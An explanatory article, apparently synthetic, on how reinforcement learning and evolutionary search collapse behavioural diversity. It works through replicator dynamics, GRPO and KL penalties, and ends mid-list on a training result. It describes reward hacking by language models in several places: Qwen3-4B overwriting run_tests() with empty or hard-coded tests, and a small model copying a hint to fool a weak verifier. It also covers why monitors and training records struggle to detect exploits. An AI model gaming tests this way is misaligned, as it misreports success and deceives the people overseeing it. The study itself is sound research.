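# How optimization pressure removes behavioural diversity and intended solutions

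## What is lost when a search is pushed hard

Many computing methods search for good solutions by trying candidates, scoring them, and producing more like those that scored well. As the search continues, it tends to concentrate on a few behaviours. If a candidate can score well without doing the intended task, those few may not include the behaviours the designers wanted.

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a LessWrong forum post, describes a small-scale example of this, in which Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, was trained on programming problems. A function called run_tests() checks each answer. The model can pass by solving the problem or by writing its own run_tests(), which overwrites the real one and can be made to pass anything. Before training, 0.09% of the model's answers contained such a replacement, and after training, about 79% passed only because of one.

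That result covers only one small model and one loophole. A proof can show what must happen in a simplified model of a search. A case report can show that something happened at least once, and a controlled experiment can show what caused it in the setting tested. Measurements of released models can show how concentrated their outputs are, but seldom why. Trials of remedies can show whether a change helped under the trial's conditions.

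An intended solution, which some papers call a "benign solution", earns reward by doing what the designer wanted. An exploit earns reward without doing the intended task, and using one is reward hacking. The proxy reward is the score that drives the search, as distinct from success at the intended task. In the coding experiment, it is essentially a pass from whichever run_tests() actually runs. The post counts an answer that both solves the problem and overwrites the test as correct, because it would have passed the real tests anyway.

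### Two kinds of search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as strings of bits. New candidates come from mutation, which changes one parent at random, and recombination, which mixes two. A fitness function scores each candidate, and selection decides which ones stay. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, a survey of mathematical results, uses a very simple version that keeps a fixed number of bit strings, each of length n. In every round, the algorithm picks one string at random and copies it, flipping each bit with probability 1/n. If the copy scores at least as well as the worst string in the population, it replaces that string.

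Selection pressure is how strongly a search favours higher-scoring behaviours over lower-scoring ones. It is low in this algorithm because every string has the same chance of becoming a parent, and the score is used only to decide which strings to discard. Even so, copies of one good string can fill the population. Premature convergence occurs when a population becomes nearly uniform before it has explored the alternatives. At worst, Sudholt notes, the algorithm then behaves like a local search around a single candidate, with the added overhead of storing many near-copies.

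Reinforcement learning changes a policy instead of a population. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible response to a prompt. Training samples responses, called rollouts, scores them and shifts the probabilities. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as a set of tests or a known answer. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It works like this:

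1. Take a prompt and sample a group of rollouts from the current policy. The DeepSeekMath team used 64 per question.
2. Score each rollout.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Adjust the model so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so, within a limit on the size of the step.
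5. Apply a KL penalty, a charge that grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning.

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. If one of the four passed by overwriting the test, it also gets +1.73. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero, and the scores for that prompt don't change the model.

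A population is finite, so a behaviour can go extinct in it. A policy can keep a behaviour at a one-in-a-million probability without reaching zero, but GRPO reinforces only responses that appear among the rollouts, and such a rare response will almost never appear in a group of 16 or 64. Takeover, the spread of one behaviour until it makes up most or all of what a search produces, can therefore happen in either setting. The language-model counterpart of premature convergence is mode collapse, in which the model concentrates its outputs on one or a few of the good answers available. The term is older than its use for language models. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, call mode collapse a known shortcoming of generative adversarial networks, a family of models best known for producing images.

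### Three losses that look alike

Suppose a model answers one programming problem 100 times. Four methods, A to D, solve the problem. Overwriting the test also gets a pass, and everything else fails. The table gives illustrative counts before training and after each of three different training runs.

| Answer | Before training | After: fewer wrong answers | After: less variety | After: exploit takeover |
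|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, method A | 16 | 32 | 68 | 4 |
| Correct, method B | 8 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct, method C | 8 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct, method D | 8 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Exploit | 2 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong and rejected | 58 | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Total correct | 40 | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Total accepted by the test | 42 | 84 | 84 | 90 |

Training is meant to remove wrong answers. In the "fewer wrong answers" run, every kind of passing answer has doubled, so their relative proportions are unchanged. The outputs as a whole are less varied only because there are fewer wrong answers, which is not a concern.

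The "less variety" run is right as often as the other run, but method A now supplies 68 of its 80 correct answers and method D no longer appears. Both runs earn the same reward because the test accepts 84 answers in each. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) state more generally in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that once a policy produces only correct outputs, the training objective gives no signal about how to divide probability among them. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) show a real case in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, using a graph-colouring puzzle with six valid answers. As training made a small model more accurate, one colouring came to dominate its correct outputs.

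*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that getting stuck on one good policy is not necessarily a problem in itself. It becomes a problem when somebody needs the alternatives. d'Aliberti and colleagues point to users who want a choice, and to systems that sample many candidates and pick the best, which gain little from 50 copies of the same candidate.

In exploit takeover, correct answers fall from 40 to 10 while accepted answers rise from 42 to 90, so this run would look like the best of the three to anyone watching only the proxy reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, track this with the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits. It rises here from 2 in 42 (about 5%) to 80 in 90 (about 89%). They also use an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy reward is hackable if some policy has a higher expected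 proxy reward than another but does worse at the true objective. The models before training and after exploit takeover are such a pair.

Mode collapse and takeover by an exploit both come from producing more of what scored well, but either can happen without the other. A model can collapse onto one correct answer even under a flawless reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes collapse as distinct from a badly specified reward, though reward hacking aggravates it. An exploit can also take over without narrowing the correct answers that remain. In the exploit column, the ten surviving correct answers are spread over the four methods exactly as they were before training.

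### Counting variety

Behavioural diversity means how many distinct behaviours a population or model produces, and how evenly. The simplest measure is the number of distinct correct methods, which falls from four before training to three after the loss of variety. This measure ignores evenness, so Method C counts once whether it appears 4 times or 40.

Entropy takes evenness into account. Write q for each method's share of the correct answers; the entropy is the sum of −q log₂ q over the methods, in bits. Before training the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives 0.53 + 3 × 0.46, or 1.92 bits. After the loss of variety they are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.75 bits. (An entropy bonus, which some training methods add to the reward, pays the model for keeping a quantity of this kind high.)

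Entropy in bits is hard to picture, so researchers often follow ecologists and convert it into an effective number, which is the number of equally common methods that would have the same entropy. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives 3.8 methods before training and 1.7 after. d'Aliberti and colleagues start from the chance that two randomly chosen correct answers use different methods, which is 1 minus the sum of the methods' squared shares. That chance is 0.72 before training and about 0.27 after. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives an effective number of 3.6 before training and 1.4 after. The two effective numbers are equal when all methods are equally common. Otherwise the second is lower because it gives rare methods less weight.

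Measured diversity depends heavily on which answers are counted. If the 58 wrong answers before training are all different, the entropy of all 100 outputs is 5.3 bits. In the run that lost only wrong answers, it falls to 3.0 bits, which looks like a collapse even though no correct method became less common. For this reason, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures diversity in the open Olmo 3 models both over all outputs and over correct ones only.

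Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard estimate, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of answers sampled, c is the number that are correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 40 correct answers in 100 and k = 4, that is 1 − 487,635/3,921,225, or 87.6%. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate, 1 − 0.6⁴, where 0.6 is the fraction of wrong answers, is biased. It gives 87.0% here.

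On a single problem, pass@k depends only on how many answers are correct, so it is the same for the run that kept its variety and the run that lost it. The connection with diversity appears when pass@k is averaged over several problems. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always repeats the same answer to each problem, right on one and wrong on the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 4 the varied model reaches 94% while the repetitive one stays at 50%. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect when they changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

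| Measure | Before training | After: fewer wrong answers | After: less variety | After: exploit takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct correct methods | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Entropy among correct answers (bits) | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.75 | 1.92 |
| Effective number of modes (squared shares) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Expected distinct correct methods in 4 samples | 1.35 | 2.29 | 1.42 | 0.38 |
| Pass@4, judged by real correctness | 88% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 35% |
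| Pass@4, judged by the exploitable test | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Hacked share | 5% | 5% | 5% | 89% |

Several of these rows are misleading when read alone. The expected number of distinct correct methods in four samples rises slightly after the loss of variety, from 1.35 to 1.42, even though the effective number of modes has fallen by more than half. d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that a gain in accuracy can hide this narrowing, because a model that is right more often has more chances to show different right answers. Pass@4 is even more misleading when scored with the exploitable test, since it is nearly perfect after a takeover that left one answer in ten correct. The effective number of modes does not change in that column because it measures variety among the remaining correct answers, not how many there are. With 16 samples instead of 100, there would be 1.6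 correct answers on average, often too few to form a pair to compare.

All of this assumes a rule for when two answers count as different. Sudholt separates diversity of genotype, the bit string itself, from diversity of phenotype, such as the number of ones in it. A population can have many different bit strings that all contain the same number of ones. For language models, d'Aliberti and colleagues use a program to group equivalent answers. In their arithmetic puzzles, 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 count as one method, and in their meal-planning task, two plans with the same ingredients in different quantities count as one. Most of their results held under coarser definitions, though those for Python programs were more sensitive to the choice. Friedman and Dieng give each pair of outputs a similarity between 0 and 1 instead of classifying them as same or different, and compute an effective number of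 distinct outputs from the whole matrix. Two unrelated outputs count as 2, two identical ones as 1, and two with a similarity of 0.5 as about 1.75.

None of these choices separates intended solutions from exploits unless someone also checks correctness independently of the reward. The trained model in *Steering RL Training* replaced the test in several ways: it wrote an empty function, hard-coded the answers to a few cases, or made up incorrect cases to fit its own faulty code. A diversity score computed over everything that passed would count these exploits as variety.

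## The mathematics of one behaviour crowding out the others

Suppose a population contains several behaviours, and every individual produces copies of itself at a rate equal to its reward. If N_i individuals have behaviour i, with reward r_i, their number grows at the rate r_i N_i. The whole population, of size N, grows at the rate R̄N, where R̄ is the average reward. Behaviour i has the share w_i = N_i/N, and differentiating that fraction gives the replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary game theory:

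dw_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄)

A behaviour's share grows when its reward is above the average and shrinks when it is below. The average reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards across the population. Variance is never negative, so the average keeps rising until every remaining behaviour has the same reward. A behaviour's reward can therefore start above the average and end up below it without changing.

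Each N_i grows exponentially, so the share at time t is proportional to w_i(0) exp(r_i t), the initial share times the exponential of reward times time. For any two behaviours,

w_i(t)/w_j(t) = [w_i(0)/w_j(0)] × exp((r_i − r_j) t)

In the ratio between two behaviours, all other behaviours cancel out. A head start only affects the ratio's starting value, while a difference in reward keeps multiplying the ratio, so the behaviour with the higher reward always overtakes eventually.

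Natural gradient ascent on a softmax policy gives the same equation, even though a policy has no individuals to copy. In a softmax policy, each behaviour has an adjustable number η_i, called its logit, and its probability w_i is exp(η_i) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all behaviours. The expected reward R̄ is the sum of w_i r_i, and its gradient with respect to η_i is w_i(r_i − R̄). Ordinary gradient ascent moves the logits in that direction. Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, which means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a matrix F, the Fisher information. For a softmax, F has w_i(1 − w_i) on its diagonal and −w_i w_j elsewhere. Multiplying F by the list of rewards gives the ordinary gradient, w_i(r_i − R̄), so multiplying that gradient by the inverse gives back the rewards. Each logit therefore rises at the rate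 r_i, and putting the logits into the softmax recovers the replicator solution. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) had earlier based a learning algorithm on the same link.

### A rare exploit and a common honest attempt

Consider a model that does one of three things with a programming problem. It makes an honest attempt 60% of the time, and these attempts pass the test 70% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.7. It uses an exploit 0.1% of the time, which always passes and so earns 1.0. The other 39.9% of its responses fail and earn nothing. The exploit is about as rare as test-overwriting was in Qwen3-4B before its training. If every honest pass is a real solution, the replicator equation gives these shares:

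| Time | Honest attempts | Exploit | Failures | Average reward | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 0.1% | 39.9% | 0.42 | 42% |
| 7 | 98.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.70 | 69% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.71 | 68% |
| 20 | 59.8% | 40.2% | under 0.1% | 0.82 | 42% |
| 25 | 24.9% | 75.1% | under 0.1% | 0.93 | 17% |
| 30 | 6.9% | 93.1% | under 0.1% | 0.98 | 5% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 99.6% | under 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.3% |

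(Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so it has no fixed meaning in steps or hours.)

Training works until about t = 7, as honest attempts displace failures and the share of problems solved rises from 42% to 69%. Once the average reward passes 0.7, honest attempts earn less than average, so their share starts to shrink. By t = 20 the model solves no more problems than it did at the start, although its reward has nearly doubled.

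The exploit overtakes honest attempts when (0.001/0.6) × exp(0.3t) = 1, which is at t = ln(600)/0.3, or about 21. An exploit that starts ten times rarer overtakes them at about 29, only slightly later, because the time grows with the logarithm of the exploit's initial rarity. The time is also inversely proportional to the reward gap. If honest attempts earned 0.95, leaving a gap of 0.05, the exploit would need until about 128. With the gap still at 0.3, it would have to start at roughly one response in 10¹⁷ to take that long.

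This analysis treats "honest attempt" as a single behaviour with a fixed reward, so it assumes that training can make the model more likely to try honestly but not more likely to succeed when it does. That is reasonable if the model cannot solve 30% of the problems. If training can instead make only the successful attempts more common, those attempts earn 1.0, the same as the exploit, and the outcome depends on how training treats behaviours with equal rewards.

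### What changes under an ordinary gradient

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO build on the ordinary gradient, in which the logit of behaviour i moves at the rate w_i(r_i − R̄). The extra factor w_i is there because a policy learns about a response only when it samples it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this does to the ratio of two outcomes. With p_i for the probability of outcome i and a_i for its advantage, r_i − R̄,

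d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Under the natural gradient, the right-hand side would be just r_i − r_j, which is always +0.3 for the exploit and honest attempts. Under the ordinary gradient it starts at 0.001 × 0.579 − 0.6 × 0.279, or about −0.17. The exploit has the higher reward and advantage, but at first it becomes less likely relative to honest attempts because they get many more updates.

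It wins eventually. Barzdukas and colleagues prove two things about a mixture of fixed behaviours whose softmax weights follow the exact ordinary gradient, provided the rewards are not all equal:

- Concentration: the share of every behaviour with less than the highest reward goes to zero.
- Amplification: if two behaviours share the highest reward and one starts out more common, the ratio between them keeps increasing.

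They credit the concentration result to earlier work on policy gradients and believe amplification to be new.

The proof of concentration does not establish how long concentration takes. Solving the equations for the three-behaviour example puts the overtaking point near t = 310,000 under the ordinary gradient, compared with 21 under the replicator equation. One unit of time need not mean the same amount of training in the two cases, so these times are not directly comparable, but the effects of rarity can be compared. Making the exploit ten times rarer at the start multiplies the time by about 100 under the ordinary gradient, whereas it adds 8 units under the replicator equation. Under the ordinary gradient, the delay grows with roughly the square of the exploit's initial rarity, so rarity does protect against the exploit in this model.

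Hennes and colleagues show the same sluggishness in a small game. A player tries to match an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The player also has a third option that always loses. By the time the opponent switches to tails, a softmax learner has made tails improbable and is slow to raise its probability again. Its shortfall against the best fixed choice grows in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of a learner that uses the replicator's exponential weights stays constant.

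On a single prompt, if averages are exact, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes every logit change faster by the same factor, about 2.2 when the pass rate is 70%. The behaviours' shares therefore follow the same path as they would without the division, but in a bit less than half the time.

### Ties

Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse is inevitable even among outcomes with equal rewards, regardless of the exploration strategy or optimization algorithm. When two outcomes are equally good, the more likely one gets the larger update, which makes it even more likely. Their equation is correct, but whether collapse follows depends on the other outcomes in the mixture and on which gradient the training uses.

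If every behaviour the model produces earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and exact gradient flow stops. A 60/40 split stays 60/40.

If some failures remain, the natural gradient removes them without changing the ratio between behaviours with equal reward, as Barzdukas and colleagues point out. This follows from the replicator solution, where a reward difference of zero multiplies the ratio by exp(0) = 1. The collapse therefore depends on the optimization algorithm.

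The claim holds for the ordinary gradient. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how far amplification goes, but the answer follows from their equations. With v_i = exp(−η_i), the ratio of shares w_i/w_j is v_j/v_i. They show that the difference between the v's of two tied behaviours never changes. The logit updates also sum to zero, so the product of all the v's is constant. As failures die out, their v's grow without limit, so the smallest v among the tied behaviours, which belongs to the leader, must shrink to zero. The other tied behaviours' v's stay above it by fixed amounts. The ratio of the leader's share to each of theirs therefore grows without limit, and the leader's share approaches 1.

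This process is slow. Suppose there are two correct answers, A at 40% and B at 20%, and the other 40% of responses are failures. A leads by 2 to 1 at the start, by 10 to 1 at about t = 95 and by 100 to 1 only at about t = 10,000. The ratio grows roughly as the square root of time, whereas Sinha and colleagues describe exponential growth. They do not account for the advantages shrinking as the failures disappear. When A leads by 10 to 1, only 0.6% of responses are failures. At 100 to 1 the figure is 0.005%, and only about one in 1,200 groups of 16 rollouts would contain a failure and therefore produce an update.

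Further loss of variety at that stage comes mainly from sampling noise. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) study a model that has to find a path between two points in a network. They prove that once the model takes only correct steps, each further update leaves its choices on average no closer to an even spread, and possibly further from it. Each update makes the sampled answers more likely. The resulting changes to the logits average to zero, but individual updates still move the logits at random. Because the distance from an even spread is a convex function of the logits, these random steps increase it on average. In their runs without a KL penalty, a one-layer transformer reached 100% training accuracy and then kept losing variety until it produced only one path for each pair of points.

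The theorem covers training without a baseline, where a correct answer produces an update even when every other answer is also correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a group of all correct answers adds no noise. Groups that mix correct and incorrect answers can still add noise, because one of two tied answers may by chance appear more often than expected.

Sinha and colleagues ran a trial in a grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. If the policy had spread itself evenly over the paths, 83% of its attempts would have ended at the first destination. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early on and finished with nearly 100% at the first. That fits their feedback mechanism, but a policy trained on samples also has noise, and the trial does not separate the two. (Their remedy scales each reward by the inverse of the outcome's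 probability.)

### Where a KL penalty settles

So far nothing has held the policy near its starting point. With a KL penalty, training maximizes expected reward minus β × KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum takes a few lines to derive. Define a distribution G over responses y:

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / ζ

where ζ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(G(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log ζ. Put this into the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel, leaving β log ζ − β × KL(π‖G). The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals G and negative otherwise, so G is the only optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* takes its title from this formula, in which the reference model plays the part of a prior belief and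 the reward that of evidence.

The formula is also the replicator solution with 1/β in place of t, so the penalty in effect stops the replicator dynamics at time 1/β. At β = 0.1, the three-behaviour example settles at the t = 10 row of the table, with about 0.03 exploits for every honest attempt. At β = 0.03, there are about 37 exploits for every honest attempt. The two are equally common at β = 0.3/ln(600), or about 0.047. A KL penalty can keep a rare exploit rare, but reducing its strength about threefold turns an almost entirely honest policy into an almost entirely exploitative one. Locating the threshold requires knowing the exploit's reward and its initial probability.

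G gives every response a nonzero probability as long as the reference model does, but that probability can still be negligible. The nonzero probabilities therefore don't show that KL and entropy regularization prevent mode collapse, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that they do.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue almost the opposite in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The formula for G implies that the log-ratio of two responses' probabilities at the optimum is their log-ratio in the reference model plus their difference in reward divided by β. In two common situations, this makes a single answer dominate even with perfect optimization.

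One behaviour can crowd out the others when the penalty is weak and rewards are unequal. At a penalty strength of β = 0.001, which is reportedly common, if two responses start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus of the same strength has the same effect.

In the other case, the rewards are equal but the reference model gives the answers different probabilities. This is the usual situation when an automatic check gives 1 to every correct answer. The reward terms cancel, so the ratio between the answers' probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model makes one correct solution much more likely than another, the optimal policy does too, and strengthening the penalty cannot make their probabilities more equal.

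That second result also favours intended solutions. In the example, 42% of the initial responses are honest passes and 0.1% are exploits. If training can single out the honest passes, they earn the same reward as the exploit, and the optimum keeps the ratio at 420 to 1 for any β. The exploit dominates at low β only if honest attempts cannot reach a reward of 1.0. Much of the danger in this analysis therefore comes from problems where the exploit passes and the model has no honest solution for training to reinforce.

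When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, they become equally likely at one value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the higher-reward response started out less likely. The formula predicted the switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's more likely response changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

Their language-model test is harder to interpret. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for answering "1" or "2", at several strengths of the KL penalty. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the untrained model already preferred. The theory by itself predicts that this preference will persist, but not that the second answer will disappear. Any run that settled on 2 had moved away from the optimum, which never favours the initially less likely of two equally rewarded answers.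 The experiment confirms that a KL penalty does not guarantee variety, but the training process, rather than the objective, probably caused part of the collapse.

Reversing the direction of the penalty, to KL(π_ref‖π), does not solve the problem either. This "forward" version is reputed to cover all the alternatives, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that some GRPO implementations may have been estimating it by accident. Its optimum is β π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. In the three-behaviour example at β = 0.1, the forward penalty gives the exploit 76% of responses, compared with 3% under the usual penalty. The same β does not make the two penalties equally strong, but the example shows that the forward penalty can still let a rare response with the top reward dominate.

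### What the equations leave out

The models above give every behaviour its own logit. In a language model, all behaviours share the same parameters, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of others. An exploit that succeeds on one problem may then become more common on thousands of others. This could be why the figure of 310,000 is a poor guide to real training, where the similarly rare exploit in Qwen3-4B did take over. Shared parameters can also help intended solutions, since practice on one problem may raise the success rate on others. The equations leave out this effect because they hold success rates fixed.

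These models also cannot introduce new behaviours. In the replicator equation, a behaviour with a share of zero stays at zero, and a response the reference model never produces is missing from the KL-regularized optimum. The usual extension of the replicator equation adds mutation, a small steady flow from each behaviour to the others. In the three-behaviour example, a flow of 1% per unit of time towards an even split would keep honest attempts from vanishing, but they would settle at only about 1% of responses.

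*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies a case of this kind, in which an answer earns reward by agreeing with the model's other answers. With ten possible answers and a pull towards the uniform distribution, only collapsed policies are stable when the pull's strength is below 0.1, and every policy ends up uniform when it is above about 0.28. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting point. These thresholds do not carry over to a fixed score, where an answer's reward does not grow as the answer becomes more common.

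The equations use exact averages, while training uses samples. At a probability of 0.1%, the exploit appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts, and at 0.01% it appears in about 0.16%. The smooth curves are calculated as if the exploit received its tiny average update at every step. In a real run, it receives no update at most steps and a large one when it appears, so it can emerge at very different times in two runs with the same settings, or may never emerge in one of them.

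## Why a reward that accepts wrong answers cannot protect right ones

An exploit that passes the check earns the same reward as a correct answer, so the reward favours neither. Moya and colleagues analyse the consequences, assuming that a verifier, the program that assigns the reward, gives 1 to every response it accepts and 0 to every response it rejects. The verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which are the exploits. Every response is therefore correct, an exploit or rejected.

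Let p_G be the probability that the model gives a correct response and p_H the probability that it gives an exploit. Acceptance, p, is p_G + p_H, and the hacked share, q, is p_H/p. The expected reward is p. A model that gives correct responses 70% of the time and exploits 20% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9, and so does a model that gives 5% correct responses and 85% exploits.

### When reward rises while correctness falls

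Correctness equals p(1 − q), so it changes at the rate

dp_G/dt = (1 − q) × dp/dt − p × dq/dt

Correctness rises when the verifier accepts a larger share of responses (p) and falls when exploits make up a larger share of the accepted ones (q). If training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, p never falls. Moya and colleagues prove that such training produces a later model with higher reward and lower correctness than an earlier one if and only if p × dq/dt exceeds (1 − q) × dp/dt at some moment.

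In the simplest example, a softmax policy chooses among one correct response, one exploit and one rejected response, each with its own logit. The ordinary gradient gives these rates for two different starting points:

| | 30% correct, 40% exploit | 20% correct, 60% exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance p | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Hacked share q | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Growth of p | 0.067 | 0.042 |
| Growth of q | 0.007 | 0.015 |
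| Correctness gained, (1 − q) × growth of p | 0.0285 | 0.0104 |
| Correctness lost, p × growth of q | 0.0051 | 0.0120 |
| Net change in correctness | +0.0234 | −0.0016 |

In the left column, the exploit is already gaining share, but correctness still rises because the model is also learning to avoid the rejected response. The exploit's share can therefore grow for some time before correctness starts to fall. It grows in both columns because the exploit and the correct answer earn the same reward, and under the ordinary gradient the more common of two tied responses gains share relative to the other.

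### What makes the hacked share grow

In a language model, correct answers and exploits share parameters, so the larger group does not always displace the smaller one. Moya and colleagues identify two influences on the share of answers that are exploits.

One reason is an effect called hack bias. Training reinforces whatever passed, so if most of the accepted responses are exploits, it mostly reinforces traits that exploits have and correct answers lack. Exploits then make up more of the next batch, which strengthens the bias further.

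The other is correctness-to-hack leakage. Suppose rejected answers tend to be long, correct ones shorter and exploits shortest of all. Training the model to prefer correct answers over rejected ones makes it briefer, which raises the likelihood of exploits even more than that of correct answers. If exploits were longer than correct answers, the same shift towards brevity would make them rarer.

For the formula, let s_G be the gradient of log p_G, the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make correct responses more likely. Define s_H and s_N in the same way for exploits and rejected responses. Then

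d/dt log(p_H/p_G) = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The first term in the brackets is leakage, and the second is hack bias. Hack bias is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients are fixed. Leakage can have either sign, and the hacked share shrinks when leakage is negative and larger in magnitude than hack bias. In the softmax example, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only when q is above one half.

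Moya and colleagues checked this in a small artificial problem with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, where they could compute every gradient exactly. They set the initial leakage to −1 and the initial hack bias to 4q, so exploits should gain at first only if q starts above 0.25. Starting from q = 0.1, correctness rose throughout. From 0.3 it rose and then fell, and from 0.5 it fell throughout. They then kept the starting q at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses, which set the initial leakage to +1, −1 or −3. Correctness fell after a brief rise at +1, fell later at −1 and never fell at −3. The wrong answers that a verifier catches can therefore affect whether the ones it misses displace correct answers.

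### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what anyone can do with a complete record of training, including every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient. Their proofs compare cases that differ in which accepted responses are correct. Training never uses that information, so if the starting model and random choices are the same, the records are identical.

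- **Detecting exploits.** In one possible case every accepted response is correct, and in another some are exploits. An alarm computed from the record goes off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
- **Identifying them.** Even if the engineer knows that exploits exist, swapping the labels "correct" and "exploit" on all accepted responses leaves the record unchanged. A guess about any one response is right under one labelling and wrong under the other.
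- **Removing them selectively.** An update that reduces exploits without reducing correct answers does the opposite once the labels are swapped. No rule based on the record can guarantee the desired result under both labellings.

A longer record does not help, because each new entry is also the same in every case.

These are worst-case results, and they allow some absurd labellings, such as one where overwriting run_tests() is the intended solution to a programming problem and working code is the exploit. Anyone who knows the task can rule that out, and Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs then no longer apply. A monitor that reads the responses may therefore work well in practice, but it needs knowledge that the reward does not provide. For example, a penalty on detected exploits depends on someone's idea of what an exploit looks like.

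### KL penalties and diversity-preserving methods

A KL penalty uses only the policy and the reference model, so it cannot guarantee selective removal either. It does limit how much an exploit's probability can change. Moya and colleagues show that if training starts at the reference model, the KL divergence stays below (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial acceptance and β is the penalty's strength. The exploit's probability can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. With an initial acceptance of 70% and β = 0.1, that limit is 1.22, which has no effect because a probability cannot change by more than 1. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points at the same initial acceptance would take a β of 15.

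At the penalty's optimum, equally rewarded responses keep their reference ratio, so the ratio of exploits to correct answers on each prompt stays the same. The penalty can stop exploits from gaining on correct answers, but it also prevents the reverse.

The same problem affects methods that preserve diversity using only the reward and the policy's own probabilities. The inverse-probability scaling of Sinha and colleagues gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. With four correct methods and one exploit, all equally rewarded, 80% of responses would be correct, which is much better than if the exploit took over. But there are often more ways to be wrong than right. In the language-model task that Moya and colleagues use, each prompt has one correct final answer and 1,023 wrong ones that the verifier accepts. If the model spread probability evenly over all 1,024 answers,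 it would be correct about 0.1% of the time.

d'Aliberti and colleagues preserve variety differently, by storing solutions that the verifier accepted during training and rehearsing them later. With a flawed verifier, exploits would enter the store too.

Preserving diversity can still help intended solutions indirectly. If a method keeps correct answers from disappearing, a reward that checks answers more accurately can then reinforce them, but the method cannot replace that reward.

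### A language model with a partial check

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model, on a task with a deliberately weak verifier. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair, so the answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a "hint" whose last two digits are right and whose first ten are wrong, so the model can exploit the verifier by copying the hint.

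Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected demonstrations. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, using only 320 responses per run, and averaged the results over five runs:

- **30% correct, 30% exploits, 40% rejected.** Acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8%.
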